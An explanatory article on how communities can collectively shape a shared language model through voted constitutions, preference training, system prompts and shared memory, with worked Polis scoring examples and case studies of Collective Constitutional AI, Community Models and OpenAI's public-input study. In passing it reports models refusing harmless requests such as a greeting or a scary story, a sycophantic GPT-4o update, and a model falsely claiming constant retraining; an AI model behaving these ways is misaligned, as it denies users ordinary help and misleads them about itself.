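# Collective steering of a shared language model: how community input can shape a model while individual conversations stay private

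## What a group shares and what each person keeps private

Collective steering of a language model means that the people who use one model decide together how it behaves for all of them. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Normally the company behind the model decides how it behaves, and every user gets the same defaults. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) report in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that the feedback used to shape those defaults typically came, at the time, from fewer than a hundred people, who followed guidelines from a handful of developers and researchers.

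Kirk and colleagues explore personalisation. An ordinary model gives each possible next word a probability that depends only on the text before it, written p(next word | words so far). A personalised model also takes account of who is asking, written p(next word | words so far, user). Collective steering instead changes the starting point for everyone's answers, by changing either the function p itself or a stretch of text that comes before every conversation. The group decides the default behaviour, meaning what the model does when a user has given no instructions of their own. A member can still ask for shorter answers, but a change to the default applies to everyone, including the people who argued against it.

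Suppose a patients' association has 300 members with the same chronic illness, who all use one assistant. A two-person office set it up on a model that an outside company hosts. Members ask it whether they can skip a dose before a wedding, whether the tablets explain a loss of sexual desire, and how to hide a bad week from an employer. They would not ask each other these things, because they meet at the annual conference and some of them are neighbours. But they have views on how the assistant should answer. Some want it to talk frankly about doses, and others want it to send people to a doctor.

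The association is invented, but its members' habits are fairly common. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, and 18% use them to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Among those who use chatbots for health, 29% would be very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one, while 26% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers people who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people, but only 31% had much trust that the conversations were private. In written answers included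 in the Center's *From the 2026 survey*, one person described researching medications they cannot discuss with relatives, and another described bringing the AI "stupid questions about my chronic illness".

### Where a group can reach the model

Most of a model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that turn the text so far into probabilities for the next word. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on what comes after pretraining, gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with scraps of web text about plant breeders' rights and the calendar for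 2009. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences.

Fine-tuning is that further training, which changes the weights of an already trained model. In its simplest form, developers show the model example requests with good answers and adjust the weights until it predicts those answers word by word. Lambert notes that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, so a small organisation can do this if it can write the examples and has a model whose weights it is allowed to change.

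Preference training works from comparisons instead. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The usual formula ties the scores to the choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

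Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead for A predicts that A wins 88% of the time. The developers then have the main model write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what people want, and too much optimisation for it produces answers that score highly without being good, so developers also keep the model close to where it started. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the pairs, making each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

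A group's single score applies to every member, including those who disagree with the majority. Suppose 200 of the 300 patients prefer the frank answer about doses and 100 prefer the cautious one. A reward model that fits those choices scores the frank answer about 0.7 higher, and training on that score pushes the assistant towards frankness for all 300.

In this field, a constitution is a written list of principles that developers train or instruct a model to follow. *Claude's new constitution* describes how Anthropic uses such a text to train its model, Claude. Claude uses the constitution to generate conversations where the principles matter, write answers that fit them, and rank possible answers. Anthropic then trains later versions of Claude on this material. The rankings serve the same purpose as human choices in ordinary preference training, so a group can change the model by rewriting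 the constitution, without judging any answers.

The same principles can also go into a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the association's office could add "explain the risks of a missed dose before suggesting a call to the clinic" in the morning and remove it by lunch.

The last way members' input can shape the model's answers is through shared memory, which consists of notes or records that the model writes during use and can read when serving other members. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop. After each exchange, a write step updates the common store using the request, the answer and anything the model did. Before the model answers the next request, which may come from a different person, a read step selects whatever looks relevant from the store, and the model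 uses it along with the new request. One member's exchange can therefore change what another member gets without any vote or training.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) records four ways in which users picture a chatbot's memory, one of which treats it as an extension of the model's training data. This confuses stored notes with trained weights, and the difference matters when someone wants their information removed. An operator can delete a note, but removing one person's words from trained weights is far harder and usually means training again without them.

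### Private from whom?

A patient who calls a conversation private may mean that other members cannot see it. Separate accounts provide most of that privacy, but they are not enough once the system draws on shared memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes leaks in which a search through shared memory returned another user's entries.

Or the patient may mean that the operator cannot see it. The operator is anyone who runs the model and could technically read its conversations, so in the example both the office and the hosting company count. Products often give the first kind of privacy without the second. Claude Tag, an assistant that works inside a team's Slack workspace, keeps its notes from one-to-one messages apart from the notes it shares with colleagues. But Anthropic stores those notes with the workspace rather than with the person's own account,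 and lists transcripts of direct messages among the records the service holds.

Giving feedback can also give the operator access to a conversation. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) document in *Position* that a thumbs up or down on ChatGPT could let OpenAI train on the entire conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. Anthropic kept conversations with feedback for up to ten years. From May 2025, a US federal court order also required OpenAI to preserve consumer chats that users had deleted. Mireshghallah and Li add that language models can infer a person's age or location from innocuous text, so removing names does not make a conversation anonymous.

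The third meaning concerns the model after the group has changed it. Fine-tuning on a conversation leaves traces in the weights, and models sometimes repeat passages of their training text to users who weren't looking for them. Someone may also probe the model just to establish that a certain person's conversation was in the training data. If the group is an association of people who share one illness, that alone would reveal that the person has the illness. The main defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of training.

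None of these protections guarantees the others. An operator could read everything 300 patients wrote, train on it under a strict mathematical limit, and release a model from which nobody could recover anything about any of them. If the office ran all the computing on patients' own phones but pooled the resulting weight changes carelessly, it could still end up with a model that outputs someone's diagnosis.

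### Consistent in what sense?

Members who agree on how their assistant should behave expect it to behave that way, and this expectation also comes apart into several.

Consistency across people means that two members who ask the same thing get the same substance, though the wording and tone can differ. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Claude's Constitution*, where they ask for a character that stays stable while its style adapts to the setting. Shared memory can break this consistency without anyone intending harm, a problem called cross-user contamination. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks a hospital-records agent to count last year's patients and correctly gets 0. Another user asks the same but explains that "last year" means the past twelve months, and correctly gets 2. The agent stores that definition, so a third user who asks the original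 question wrongly gets 2. In tests with GPT-4o, harmless notes of this sort spoiled between 57% and 71% of later runs. Those runs used tasks the researchers had paired with a related note, so the rate in everyday use is presumably lower.

Consistency over time means that the assistant's behavior changes only when the group changes the rules. Hosting companies replace and update models on their own schedule, and an update can undo what a community thought it had settled. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, although OpenAI's published rules prohibited sycophancy.

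In that episode, the model also failed to follow the agreed rules. This is a separate problem, because a model can break a rule consistently, for everyone, for years. *SpecEval* audits models against their makers' published rules, using language models as judges. Anthropic's models followed their maker's rules most closely, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the company's constitution at the time. Newer models may do better, but adopting a rule still doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

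How a group writes its rules affects how well anyone can check whether the model follows them. Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules make violations easier to spot, but they still prefer to explain their reasons and rely on judgement. They worry, in part, that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its behaviour more broadly. A model that learns always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, may come to put protecting itself ahead of meeting people's needs. The patients face the same choice with "always refer to a doctor". They can verify that rule in an afternoon, but it may make the assistant worse in many other ways.

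### Five channels from person to model

A member's wishes can travel to the model by five routes, and each puts a different kind of privacy under strain.

| Channel | What the member gives up | Where it reaches the model | Privacy at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on rules | Proposed rules and votes on them | A constitution, through training or the system prompt | From other members, if a proposal or a pattern of votes points to its author |
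| Judgements of sample answers | Choices between answers to invented requests | Preference training | From the operator, who learns the member's opinions but sees no conversation |
| Ratings of real conversations | A rating and, usually, the conversation beneath it | Preference training | From the operator, who receives the exchange, and then from anyone studying the changed model |
| Aggregate summaries | Conversations that software condenses into general descriptions | New rules or training examples that the operator draws from the summaries | From the operator, whose software reads the originals, and from other members if a summary fits only a few people |
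| Shared memory | Notes that the model writes while serving the member | Text that the model reads while serving others | From other members first, and from the operator, who holds the store |

The entry for summaries depends heavily on the size of the group. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces prompts that ask a model to summarize a conversation in general terms, such as a request for help with a trigonometry problem. In these prompts, the worst privacy score is only for summaries with names, places or anything else that could identify an individual or a small number of people. The summary "asked about pregnancy while taking this drug" identifies nobody among millions of users, but among 300 patients it may describe two women, and the others might well guess who they are.

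Votes and sample judgements have the strong advantage of needing no real conversations, but the best evidence of what members need is in the conversations they want to keep private. CIP's *Community Models*, which let several communities write their own principles for a chatbot, found that people tend to propose abstract values before concrete needs. The patients would vote for honesty and respect by a wide margin. Their conversations, though, might show that forty of them have asked how to stretch a prescription they cannot afford. None of them would raise this in a meeting, and the assistant may be giving them bad advice about it.

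Keeping histories apart also measurably reduces performance in more ordinary work. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that shares procedures between users but keeps each person's preferences in that person's own store. On a benchmark of website tasks, it raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model, over a version that could draw only on the user's own history. A procedure for booking a flight can be separated from the person who worked it out, but a patient's question about stopping the tablets while trying to conceive cannot, because the details that would help the association improve its assistant are the ones she would not want other members to read.

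## Voting on written rules for the model

Voting on rules does not require access to the patients' conversations. Members propose rules, vote on each other's proposals, and give the winning rules to the operator as a constitution. How much control members get depends on how the group turns thousands of votes into a short list of rules.

The best-known experiments have used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on short statements. Polis first drew wide attention in Taiwan, where activists and officials used it to discuss new regulations.

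### How Polis groups voters

The convener, here the association's office, writes an opening question and a few seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose Agree, Disagree or Pass. They can also submit a statement of up to 140 characters, which goes to other participants either at once or after the convener approves it. Participants can't reply to each other. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis*, their description of the method, that the lack of threads makes it harder for one person to take the discussion off topic.

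The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Much of the table is usually empty because few people vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. It then uses a standard technique, principal components analysis, to find the two directions along which people's votes differ most. These become the axes of a flat map, where people who vote alike sit close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into two, three, four and five groups in turn, and the software keeps the division with the most clearly separated groups.

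The grouping doesn't use the wording of the statements. In a 2015 consultation on Uber in Taiwan, the votes of 1,238 people divided them into one group that supported the company and one that opposed it. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. The convener is looking for statements that both groups support.

### Group-aware consensus

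If the office simply counted all the votes together, a large group could win every contest. Polis therefore offers a score called group-aware consensus. It starts from the share of each group g that agrees with a statement s:

P(g, s) = (1 + number in g who agree with s) / (2 + number in g who voted on s)

The score multiplies these shares together, one for each group:

C(s) = P(g₁, s) × P(g₂, s) × …

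The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, from the organisation behind Polis, explains that the extra 1 and 2 set the share at one half when nobody in a group has voted and pull it towards one half when only a few people have.

Suppose 200 patients vote, and the software puts 160 of them in one group and 40 in another. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one support a rule, it gets 152 + 12 = 164 votes, or 82%, and scores 153/162 × 13/42, about 0.29. A rule that 75% of each group supports gets only 150 votes but scores 121/162 × 31/42, about 0.55.

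Forty people can therefore block a rule that most of the other 160 want, as the designers intended. But the score is hard to interpret on its own, because each additional group multiplies it by another number below one. A rule with 85% support in every group scores about 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five.

The formula also ignores group size, so a score meant to stop a majority from overruling a minority can favour a rule that most of the larger group opposes. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30, in which 60 people support a statement. If 60% of each group supports it, the product of the shares is 0.36. If all 30 members of the smaller group but only 30 of the larger group support it, the product rises to 0.43.

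The score also depends heavily on how the software divides voters into groups. Blair and colleagues applied it to approval votes from the 2007 French presidential election, and it ranked the centrist Bayrou 11th out of 12 candidates, although 47% of voters approved of him. They propose splitting the voters by each of the other statements in turn, into those who agree with it and those who don't, and averaging the results. Bayrou ranks first under this method.

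Missing votes make the problem worse. When Blair and colleagues hid part of a complete set of votes, the group-aware ranking degraded noticeably once fewer than half remained. When they imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show and kept only a small share of the votes, the ranking was partly the reverse of the true one. Across the public Polis data sets they looked at, the median share of possible votes cast was 15.5%.

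An association of 300 can avoid much of this by keeping the list short. With 40 statements, most members could vote on all of them. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, found that people vote on more statements when the list looks short enough to finish. Gelauff also advises conveners to run their own analysis after voting closes. Polis starts each regrouping from the previous one, so nobody can use the votes alone to reproduce the groups it reports.

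### Rules that only some members need

Because the formula divides by all the votes in a group, a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement. Suppose a member proposes that the assistant should ask about pregnancy before discussing a change of dose. In each group, 30% agree and everyone else passes because the matter doesn't concern them. The rule scores about 0.09, even though nobody disagreed with it.

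Many members might never see a statement that most voters pass on, because Polis shows statements in a semi-random order that favours those with many agreements and few passes. Under the formula Small and colleagues give, a statement with 30% agreement and 70% passes is about 90 times less likely to come up next than one with 90% agreement and 5% passes, other things being equal. New statements get a boost that fades as votes come in.

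The votes also don't record how much a rule matters to each member. A member who would mildly prefer a friendlier tone and a member who fears a dangerous drug interaction each click Agree once. Small and colleagues suggested letting people mark a statement as important to them, which would help the second member if the score counted those marks.

A minority gets a veto only if its members vote alike on enough statements for the software to place them in their own group. The forty patients who stretch prescriptions they cannot afford probably disagree about everything else, so the software would split them between both groups and they would have no veto in either. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, describes constitutions produced by this kind of vote as a form of majority rule. That description roughly fits these forty patients, but it is too strong for a minority that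 the software detects, because that minority has a veto.

Other selection methods could treat them better. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) develops an algorithm that guarantees proportional representation, so that a large enough minority gets some of the chosen statements. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a method in the same field, computational social choice, than by Polis's summary. But proportionality suits a report on public opinion better than a constitution. A report can list both "always refer to a doctor" and "answer dosing questions directly", but an assistant given both rules must break one, and may not break the same one every time.

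The votes themselves can become public. Gelauff assembled the voting records of 271 Polis conversations largely by searching the web for mentions of them, since conveners who publish a report also make the votes available for download. The files contain no names, but among 300 people who know each other, a long voting record could still identify someone. The office could keep the raw votes to itself and reword proposals before sending them out, but this would give it more power over what people vote on.

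### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, used Polis to write a constitution and trained a model on it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles from such a public process.

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They included only people who had recently read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements and required each participant to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each, little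 more than the required 30.

CIP then moderated the statements by criteria agreed with Anthropic in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, and requests that no constitution could fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements. Polis found two opinion groups, and the median group-aware score was 0.70.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. The researchers wanted the same number, so they took statements from the top of the ranking until they reached it. The lowest-ranked statement they included scored 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% support in both groups. This cutoff fell near the middle of the ranking, where many statements had similar scores. Each statement had about 140 votes on average, and if the groups were of similar size, chance alone could easily shift a score by 0.05. A different thousand Americans would probably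 have produced mostly the same rules, but rather different ones near the cutoff.

The researchers merged similar statements and rephrased them as instructions, producing 75 principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) compares these with the company's own 58. About half of the concepts overlap. The public's list puts more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. It has no close match for Anthropic's rule against offering medical advice, even though one of the seed statements was similar.

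Some of the winning principles in the public constitution are very vague. Under them, trainers should prefer the response that has "the most good qualities", or is "most acceptable", or "more convenient". These principles probably passed because nobody objects to such qualities. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found evidence in Polis data against another explanation, that the scoring method favors vague statements because each group reads them its own way. Highly ambiguous statements did not win over people who were initially opposed, and they made supporters less enthusiastic.

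A more serious problem arose with the questions on which people disagreed. One statement put the common good ahead of individual preferences, another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, and neither met the threshold for inclusion. The public therefore gave the model no instruction on the matter, and the developer's other training decided it. The same could happen to the patients. If the two groups disagree about how frank the model should be about doses, neither the frank rule nor the cautious one will pass, and the hosting company's default will stay in place without anyone having voted for it.

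The researchers identified participants only by a random number and chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy. As a result, they could not check whether, say, older or poorer participants had lost more of the rules they wanted.

### Training on the public's rules

The researchers trained a model on these rules using Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic had introduced a year earlier. The model first answers a set of difficult prompts, criticises its answers against a principle from the constitution and rewrites them. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a given principle. Developers use these choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, for preference training.

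Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. They used the same underlying model, prompts, human feedback, number of training steps and random seed, so any difference between the two should come from the rules.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that the work was harder than the team had expected. Early versions of the model answered "hey" with an apology for having been "inappropriate and harmful", because their training rewarded harmlessness far more than helpfulness, and the team had to rebalance the two. The team also later regretted using the same set of prompts for both constitutions, because some of the public's principles were not relevant to any of the prompts. A principle with no relevant prompts can have almost no effect on the model, even if people voted for it.

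The two finished models performed similarly on most measures. The last two rows of the table come from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better answer. Their choices give each model an Elo score, as in chess, with Anthropic's existing model Claude Instant 1.2 fixed at zero.

| Measure | Model with the public's rules | Model with Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
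| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

A lead of 22 Elo points means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the gap in harmlessness only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier account reports no significant difference. Either way, letting the public set the rules reduced performance very little on these measures.

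The clearest difference was in social bias. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, including age, religion and disability. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. The difference was especially large for disability, which may reflect the public's principles on accessibility. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

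Political leaning barely changed. Both models answered opinion-poll questions more like liberal Americans than conservative ones. Answers from the public's model were also 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. It did so because a representative sample of Americans had voted for a model that stays neutral.

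Individual answers show the effect of the rules more vividly, although the researchers wrote their prompts to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the other model declined to take a view. The public's model also refused to write a very scary story about death. One of its 75 principles favours the response that is "least scary", but the people who voted for it were presumably not thinking of users who ask for scary stories.

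The principle that favours signs of "learning from mistakes and improvement" seems to have led the public's model to make a false claim about itself. When the researchers asked whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and claimed that its makers were constantly training it on new data. The model with Anthropic's rules correctly said that its knowledge was fixed. The public's constitution contains many principles about honesty, but the one about improvement can apparently outweigh them. The researchers had added each principle independently and left the model to resolve any conflicts.

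These failures come largely from voting on abstract sentences. Participants never saw the answers a rule would produce, so they couldn't see how "least scary" would affect a request for fiction. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples of model behaviour, and OpenAI's public-input study later used sample answers. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles.

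Polis is also poorly suited to producing a document like Anthropic's current constitution, which relies more on reasons and judgement than on rules. People vote on one sentence at a time, not on the reasons behind it or on which sentence should take priority when two conflict. The patients could still vote on what they want and then ask two or three members to write it up with reasons, provided everyone gets to approve the result.

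### Community Models

CIP later built Community Models, a tool that lets any group write a constitution in Polis and apply it to a language model without any training. The model analyses each question against the constitution, drafts an answer, evaluates the draft against the principles, and refines it before showing it to the user.

One group that used it was the Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison terms. Under their constitution, the model must always recommend contacting a lawyer before the parole officer. If a member on parole is caught drink-driving and asks what to do, the draft answer might suggest calling the parole officer first. The evaluation step should catch this, and the member should see a version that recommends calling a lawyer first.

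According to the group's entry in the *Community Model Library*, members had asked Claude and ChatGPT almost exactly this question, and both gave boilerplate advice like the parole department's. Members also had few safe places to ask, because the department employs their therapists, who may relay what they hear to parole agents. The group wanted the model to understand post-incarceration syndrome and extreme isolation. They also wanted it to answer questions about pronouns without treating them as offensive, since ideas about gender had changed while members were in prison.

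The rule about lawyers shows this channel at its best. It is concrete, outsiders would probably not have thought of it, and members could agree on it without revealing who had been in trouble with a parole officer. It also came from a group that began with specific questions existing chatbots had answered badly. CIP now recommends starting from such failures. *C3AI* recounts earlier research that similarly found value in being specific. Training on a few general principles about the good of humanity produces a fairly harmless assistant, but specific principles are better at steering the finer details of its behaviour.

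Two other communities wrote different kinds of rules. Nigerian social media influencers wanted a model that warns them about ethical red lines on privacy and misinformation, respects the country's varied cultural and religious norms, and suggests local solutions before outside ones. Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy asked for knowledge of local government, data protection in line with Sri Lankan law, and explanations that use local examples. They also wanted fluency in Sinhala and Tamil as well as English. A constitution can tell a model which language to answer in, but it can't improve the model's Sinhala if that is poor.

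According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Second Life* chat page, chat history is saved in the user's own browser. This should keep conversations hidden from members on other devices, but not necessarily from whoever runs the model.

All three communities finished their constitutions and got working chatbots. CIP says the people who wrote the rules often didn't use the models much afterward, but it gives no usage figures.

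### Personal assistants or institutions

CIP concludes that it had asked communities to govern the wrong thing, because a person using a chatbot can get most of what the constitution would have provided by typing "I'm a journalist in Colombo, use local examples." It recommends collective rules for systems that affect a whole community and that no individual controls, such as hospital triage, AI tutoring across a school district, or legal tools in state courts. Patients, for example, cannot use a prompt to change how a hospital's AI decides who is seen first.

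The argument about control is sound, but the low usage is weak evidence for it. These chatbots were on a separate website and competed with products that people already had open. CIP says it should have solved distribution first. Even a constitution that improved every answer might have attracted just as few users under those conditions. Because so few people used the models, nobody learned much about whether the rules made the answers better.

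Prompting also works only for people who know what to ask for. A man recently out of prison who doesn't realise that calling his parole officer could send him back won't tell his chatbot to warn him. Under the group's rule, the chatbot warns him anyway. Collective defaults therefore help the least informed members most, and those members are probably underrepresented among the people who write constitutions.

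The scoring problems also matter more in institutions. A patient who dislikes the association's assistant can go back to ChatGPT, but a patient in the emergency department has nowhere to take a complaint about the triage rules. If group-aware consensus discards a rule that only a small group needs, that group has to go without it. Ballot secrecy is also more important in institutions, because hospital staff or schoolchildren would be voting on rules for a system that belongs to people with power over them.

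The patients' association lies somewhere between the two. Its members are free to leave, so its assistant needs a reason to exist beyond a democratic constitution. Information about the drug, the clinics and the usual mistakes might be enough, and a vote could help with the mistakes.

### Training the rules in or checking them each time

A group that has agreed on its rules must still decide whether to train them into the model's weights, as Huang and colleagues did, or to have it consult them whenever it answers, as Community Models does.

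Training costs more at the start. It requires a model whose weights the group may change, a set of prompts that brings every rule into play, and people who know the method. In its account, Anthropic doubts that the team could have managed without working closely with the original developers of Constitutional AI. Once training is over, the rules add nothing to the cost of an answer. Checking each answer costs less at the start but more with use. If each of the four steps is a separate call to the model, a question costs several times as much and takes longer. The model also has to reread the rules every time, and the 75 public principles run to about a thousand words. The added cost is trivial for 300 patients, but for a hospital system that handles millions of requests it could soon exceed the cost of training.

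Written rules are far easier to change. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* lists 22 models, including one for a Moroccan business community and one that imitates the film director Werner Herzog, and several have reached a fourth or fifth version. But the operator can also easily revise the rules without telling members. The association could guard against this by publishing the constitution with its date and letting members compare it with the version the assistant actually uses.

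Reliability is harder to judge, because neither project measured how often its model followed its rules. Trained rules apply even when nobody mentions them, but if one affects other behaviour, the cause is hard to trace. When the model checks a draft against written rules, the office can see from the evaluation which rule led to a change, if the software keeps a record. That record contains the member's conversation, so reading it takes away some of the member's privacy. The same model also writes and checks the draft, so if it misapplied a rule while writing, it may well do so again while checking.

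It makes sense for a small group to start with a written constitution before training a model on it. The patients can watch how their rules work for a few months, fix the ones that work badly, and pay for training only if the rules have settled and the extra cost of each answer has become a burden. If the hosting company replaces the model, the patients can use the same written constitution with the new one, but they would have to repeat any training.

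## Judging sample answers to invented requests

A group can avoid surprises like the "least scary" rule by judging answers instead of rules. Someone invents a request, a model writes several answers, and members say which they prefer. The operator then works out rules from their choices, or uses the choices for preference training.

The association's office might invent a patient who wants to skip a dose before a wedding, and show members three answers: a frank explanation of the risks, a bare referral to the clinic, and something in between. Members can judge these without saying whether they have ever skipped a dose or finding a wording that covers every case. Someone else has to find that wording, which gives them a good deal of power over the result.

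### From rankings to rules

OpenAI tried this with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 invented prompts on matters where people reasonably disagree, and ranked four answers to each. A model had written three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the best reply, and GPT-4o had written the fourth.

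To compare these rankings with the Spec, the researchers asked a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in text before it answers, to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

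The 80% agreement between people's rankings and the model's is hard to interpret. The model's rankings reflect one model's reading of the Spec, and that model had already been trained on data about human preferences. This training may partly explain the agreement. OpenAI accepts that it probably influenced the rankings. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help separate the effect of the Spec from that of the earlier training.

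The researchers then tried two ways of using the disagreements to revise the Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked at cases where people's rankings differed from the Spec-based ones, drafted a change to the Spec, and reran the rankings with the new text. It kept the changes that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the manual method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported, opposed or didn't mention each one.

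The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researcher's approach doesn't scale to very large groups, but the patient group is small enough for it. If all 300 members ranked ten prompts each, they would write 3,000 explanations, which two people could read in a week or two.

Neither method determined what went into the Spec. OpenAI staff weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that individual choices can't reveal. The company was also less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, describes one proposal that OpenAI adopted and two that it didn't. The adopted change clarifies that the model may write political content for a broad audience,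 whichever politician or party it concerns. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had better safeguards.

OpenAI's reasoning on political targeting is fair, because someone who compares four versions of one campaign message can't see what happens when a campaign sends a million of them. But the participants, about 1,000 people, had no say in that decision, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant, so their role was in effect advisory. The patients' office could give its members much more control by letting them vote on the proposed rules, with the sample answers attached.

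### Recording the reasons

A ranking doesn't record why people preferred one answer to another. If patients prefer the frank answer about doses, they may like its honesty, its length or its friendly tone, and a reward model could learn to reward any of these. OpenAI therefore also asked participants what a good answer should do. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned the replies into a public data set of rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for scoring answers to a given request.

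After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants saw six possible criteria and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own. The researchers used language models to filter out unusable entries such as "I like this", which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of about 15 per prompt.

Many of the participants' criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted it to include "relevant Islamic context". The full data set, CoVal-full, keeps both criteria. A second version, CoVal-core, keeps at most four per prompt. To make it, language models and human reviewers merged redundant criteria, then chose the highest-rated ones that were compatible.

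The core rubric for Senegal includes neither view about religion. As with the public constitution, training on the core rubrics would leave the model to handle such disputed questions as it already does. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among the people they surveyed.

The full version has a different bias. If an answer meets a criterion, the criterion contributes

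mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

to the answer's score. The researchers add up these contributions and divide by the highest total any answer could reach. The fourth root means that sixteen raters count for only twice as much as one. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so each of those has a single rating, from its author. Someone who writes a criterion and gives it +10 therefore adds as much weight as sixteen people who give another criterion an average of +5.

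That could help the patient who fears a dangerous drug interaction, whose vote on Polis would count no more than a vote for a friendlier tone. But it would equally help a member who wants the assistant to recommend her brother's pharmacy. CoVal-core doesn't solve this problem. It favours the criteria with the highest average ratings, so a criterion rated only by its author, at +10, has an advantage over one that sixteen people rated +5 on average. Once chosen, a criterion with a single rating counts as much as any other, because an answer's score is the share of the rubric that it satisfies.

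To test whether the scores predict what people like, Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study with 140 of the prompts and 982 raters, of whom 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. For each prompt, the raters ranked three answers. One was the crowd's original favourite, and the other two were a language model's rewrites of it. The model wrote one to satisfy more of the criteria. It wrote the other without seeing the criteria, to be more helpful and clear in general.

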